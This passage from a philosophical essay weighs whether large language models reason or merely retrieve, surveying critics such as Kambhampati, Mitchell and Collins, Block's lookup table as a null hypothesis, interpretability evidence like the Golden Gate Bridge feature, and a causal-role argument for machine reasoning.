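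Mitchell's position has shifted, partly because the technology has. In 2021 she said that machines couldn't transfer their brilliance to new domains, citing a program that had to relearn an Atari game if someone moved the paddle a few pixels. In a 2025 column that Turing Post quotes, she called the performance of reasoning models impressive but said its robustness was largely untested on tasks without clear answers. She now finds it hard to say what transfer means for a system trained on nearly everything. That is a reasonable response to new evidence, but it makes the charge harder to test with new tasks. She hopes that studying the models' internal activity will settle how they work.

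Shojaee and colleagues at Apple make a narrower charge about organization, that reasoning models "fail to use explicit algorithms" and reason inconsistently as puzzles grow. They found that ordinary language models did better than reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on harder ones, and both failed completely on the hardest. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* replies that individual failures can't prove an ability is absent, and that small problems are the right place to look for it. This is correct about reasoning in general, but it doesn't answer the complaint about inconsistency. Answering it would require evidence that a model uses the same method on small and large puzzles.

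The sociologist Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, agrees that computers can make discoveries, even ones beyond human ability, in a closed domain with fixed rules or clean data. He denies that they can make genuine scientific discoveries, because scientists have to invent language together to describe problems nobody foresaw. A program called BACON "rediscovered" Kepler's laws of planetary motion in the 1980s, but people had already chosen data that fitted those laws. Collins's objection concerns contact with other scientists rather than a machine's internal organization, so it would also apply to a person who had every relevant skill but no such contact. It gives little reason to doubt that a model can prove a theorem.

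| Critic | Main charge | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues | Words without meaning | Perhaps a model connected to the world |
| Kambhampati in 2024 | Approximate retrieval | Planning that survives a change of names |
| Kambhampati in *Position* | Text that doesn't logically lead to the answer | Answers that follow from altered steps |
| Mitchell | Organization unlike ours, with some memorization | Internal records that many tasks share |
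| Shojaee and colleagues | No consistent algorithm | One method for puzzles of all sizes |
| Collins | No membership in a scientific community | A model that helps scientists agree on what counts as data |

None of these critics relies on Searle's claim that a machine with exactly our organization might still understand nothing. Bender and Collins come closest, because they require something outside the machine. But Searle thought that connecting a computer to cameras and motors wouldn't make it understand.

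We can't tell from a critic's praise for a model's results which charge the critic has dropped. Quanta Magazine quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus and his coauthor Ernest Davis, who say that even very successful mathematicians may highlight an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medal on their CVs all their lives. Someone could admire a model's gold medal for that reason and still doubt that it won by reasoning. Because the Olympiad sets new problems every year, that doubt would have to be about how the model worked out its answers, not whether it had stored them.

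### Block's table as a null hypothesis

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), propose to treat the claim that models are mere lookup machines like Block's table as a null hypothesis, which researchers keep until the evidence refutes it. They compare this to Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal psychology against crediting an animal with a complex ability if something simpler, such as a reflex, would explain its behavior.

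The worry behind the proposal is realistic. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce random labels for huge numbers of items, which the networks must have memorized because there was no rule to learn. A language model trained on trillions of tokens has a lot of text it could have memorized and could retrieve. Millière and Buckner nevertheless conclude that language models are more than lookup machines, because the models can combine patterns from their training text flexibly enough to produce something new. They add that many empiricist philosophers have thought this kind of flexible copying could be a basis for intelligence.

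Researchers have to test the null hypothesis separately for each task. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) reports that leading models can reproduce some published measurements of molecules digit for digit. Claude Opus 5 did so more than half the time on two standard data sets while writing very little reasoning. On a third data set, only a few models retrieved stored values, and only when they reasoned at length. The reason isn't known, but the result means that long reasoning can help a model remember an answer, so it isn't always a sign that the model worked the answer out.

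If Block's lookup table is the null hypothesis, failing to refute it for some task doesn't show that it's true. Refuting it doesn't show that a model reasons, either, because a model that classifies lesions by looking for rulers in the images isn't a lookup table but is still using a shortcut. Critics and defenders would do better to test several specific alternatives, including shortcuts, as well as the table.

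Simplicity is also a doubtful reason to treat lookup as the default explanation. A table is easy to describe but takes an enormous amount of storage. The network that learned addition by rotation ended up with a more compact method than the memorized answers it replaced. If a simpler explanation is one that requires less machinery, then a table is the more complicated explanation for many tasks.

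### A case for understanding

Beckmann and Queloz examine the internal workings of language models to argue against the view that they are lookup machines. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three kinds. In conceptual understanding, a model connects many descriptions of a thing to one internal representation. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects representations into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. In principled understanding, it replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them.

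Their main example of the first kind comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and that was strongest only when the bridge was present. After they forced this pattern to ten times its usual maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore affects what the model writes, rather than merely indicating that the bridge is present.

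This is good evidence that the model has one representation where a table would have thousands of separate entries. It is weaker evidence of how the model uses that representation when nobody interferes, because a tenfold increase takes the network far outside its normal operation. Smaller changes with specific effects would be more convincing. For example, if researchers replaced the representation of the Golden Gate Bridge with that of the Brooklyn Bridge, the model should place the bridge in New York and also change its color.

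The evidence for principled understanding is strongest in small networks, such as the one that learned to add by rotation. Beckmann and Queloz accept that large models mix such methods with memorized text and crude shortcuts, often on the same task, and that this makes them unlike people. They therefore recommend asking which mechanism a model uses for a given task rather than trying to classify models as a whole. Their conclusion is persuasive if understanding means connecting things in this way. Someone who agrees with Searle would accept all the experimental results but reject that definition.

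### Why the invariance argument doesn't help

Even if a silicon copy of a brain would think, that gives no reason to believe that a language model thinks. The invariance argument begins with a thinker and replaces its parts while keeping their interactions. Developers instead trained language models to predict what people write, and no unit in a model replaced a particular neuron. The argument is still a fair answer to someone who denies that language models think only because they run on silicon.

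The argument implies that if a language model reasons on one company's chips, a copy that goes through the same steps on another company's chips reasons too. It doesn't cover distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to reproduce a larger model's answers, because training on answers need not preserve the organization behind them. Similarly, even if everyone who wrote a language model's training text was reasoning, it doesn't follow that the model reasons, though it may have come to do so by another route.

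### A different argument for reasoning

A defender of language models needs an argument that doesn't depend on copying a brain. It could have two premises:

1. A system reasons about a problem if it has internal states that stand for premises and intermediate results, and these states lead to its conclusion because of what they stand for.
2. Some language models have such states when they solve certain problems.

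The first premise describes reasoning by its causal role, much as Armstrong and Lewis describe belief, but at a coarser level than neurons. It allows a person, a Martian and a computer to reason in quite different ways. Carroll (2026), in *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins*, interviews a philosopher who thinks language models resemble human thinkers more than we suppose, but the two premises don't require this resemblance.

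Suppose we tell a model that a shop closes at six and that it is now seven, and it says that the shop is closed. To test the second premise, we could look for the state that records the present time and change it to five. The model should then say that the shop is open and, if we ask, that it will stay open for an hour.

The most serious problem with the first premise is that it may be too generous. An adding machine has a counter that stands for a number and affects the result because it stands for that number, but few people would say that the machine reasons. A defender could require the states to work together across many subjects and in new combinations, but it isn't obvious how many would be enough. Worse, a defender could choose a threshold that today's models happen to pass.

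The best way to prevent this is to define the role before looking at any model, using cases both sides agree on. The role should include people and Martians and exclude Block's table. The two premises pass that test, because later entries in the table don't depend on the content of earlier ones. The adding machine then becomes a borderline case, and a defender can admit that it does a very limited kind of calculation without calling it a thinker. This doesn't answer someone like Harnad, who thinks reasoning has to be felt. That disagreement is about what reasoning is, so no further experiment on a language model would resolve it.

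The second premise has a different problem, because the evidence covers only a small part of what models do. Researchers have found states that hold the sum in questions about months, and intermediate values that affect the answers to small systems of equations. They haven't traced the steps by which a model proves a difficult theorem. A flexible enough search can also find states that seem to play a role but that the model doesn't use. Representing a premise is also different from drawing a conclusion from it. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar distinction when they conclude that models represent the world but that the evidence is inconclusive on whether models have beliefs and desires.

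Some of the states could be in the text a model writes rather than in the network. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating written reasoning as what carries a process from one round of computation to the next, whatever the words mean in English. This fits the first premise, which is about what a state does, not how it reads. It also shows how Kambhampati could be right about a particular text while the model is still reasoning. If a number in the text determined the answer but a later word such as "therefore" had no effect, only the number would be part of the model's reasoning.

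For simple arithmetic and a few similar tasks, then, a defender can make a reasonable case for the second premise. For most of the tasks that impress people, the defender has to infer it from the fact that models solve new problems that nobody could have answered for them. It is hard to see how they could do so without states that play some such role. This inference is plausible, and much stronger than it was when models failed at renamed block puzzles, but it doesn't establish which states play the role or how closely their organization resembles ours.

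### The matching mistakes

People who defend language models with the story of the silicon brain apply an argument about emulation to systems trained to imitate. Critics make the reverse mistake when they argue that a model doesn't reason because Block's table could hold the same conversation. Block's example shows that sensible conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't show that any particular system lacks intelligence.

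A critic who uses the table to argue against a real model would need evidence that the model works like a table on the same task. For example, the model might fail when the question changes slightly, or researchers might find that altering the time in the shop problem changes one reply but none of the related ones.
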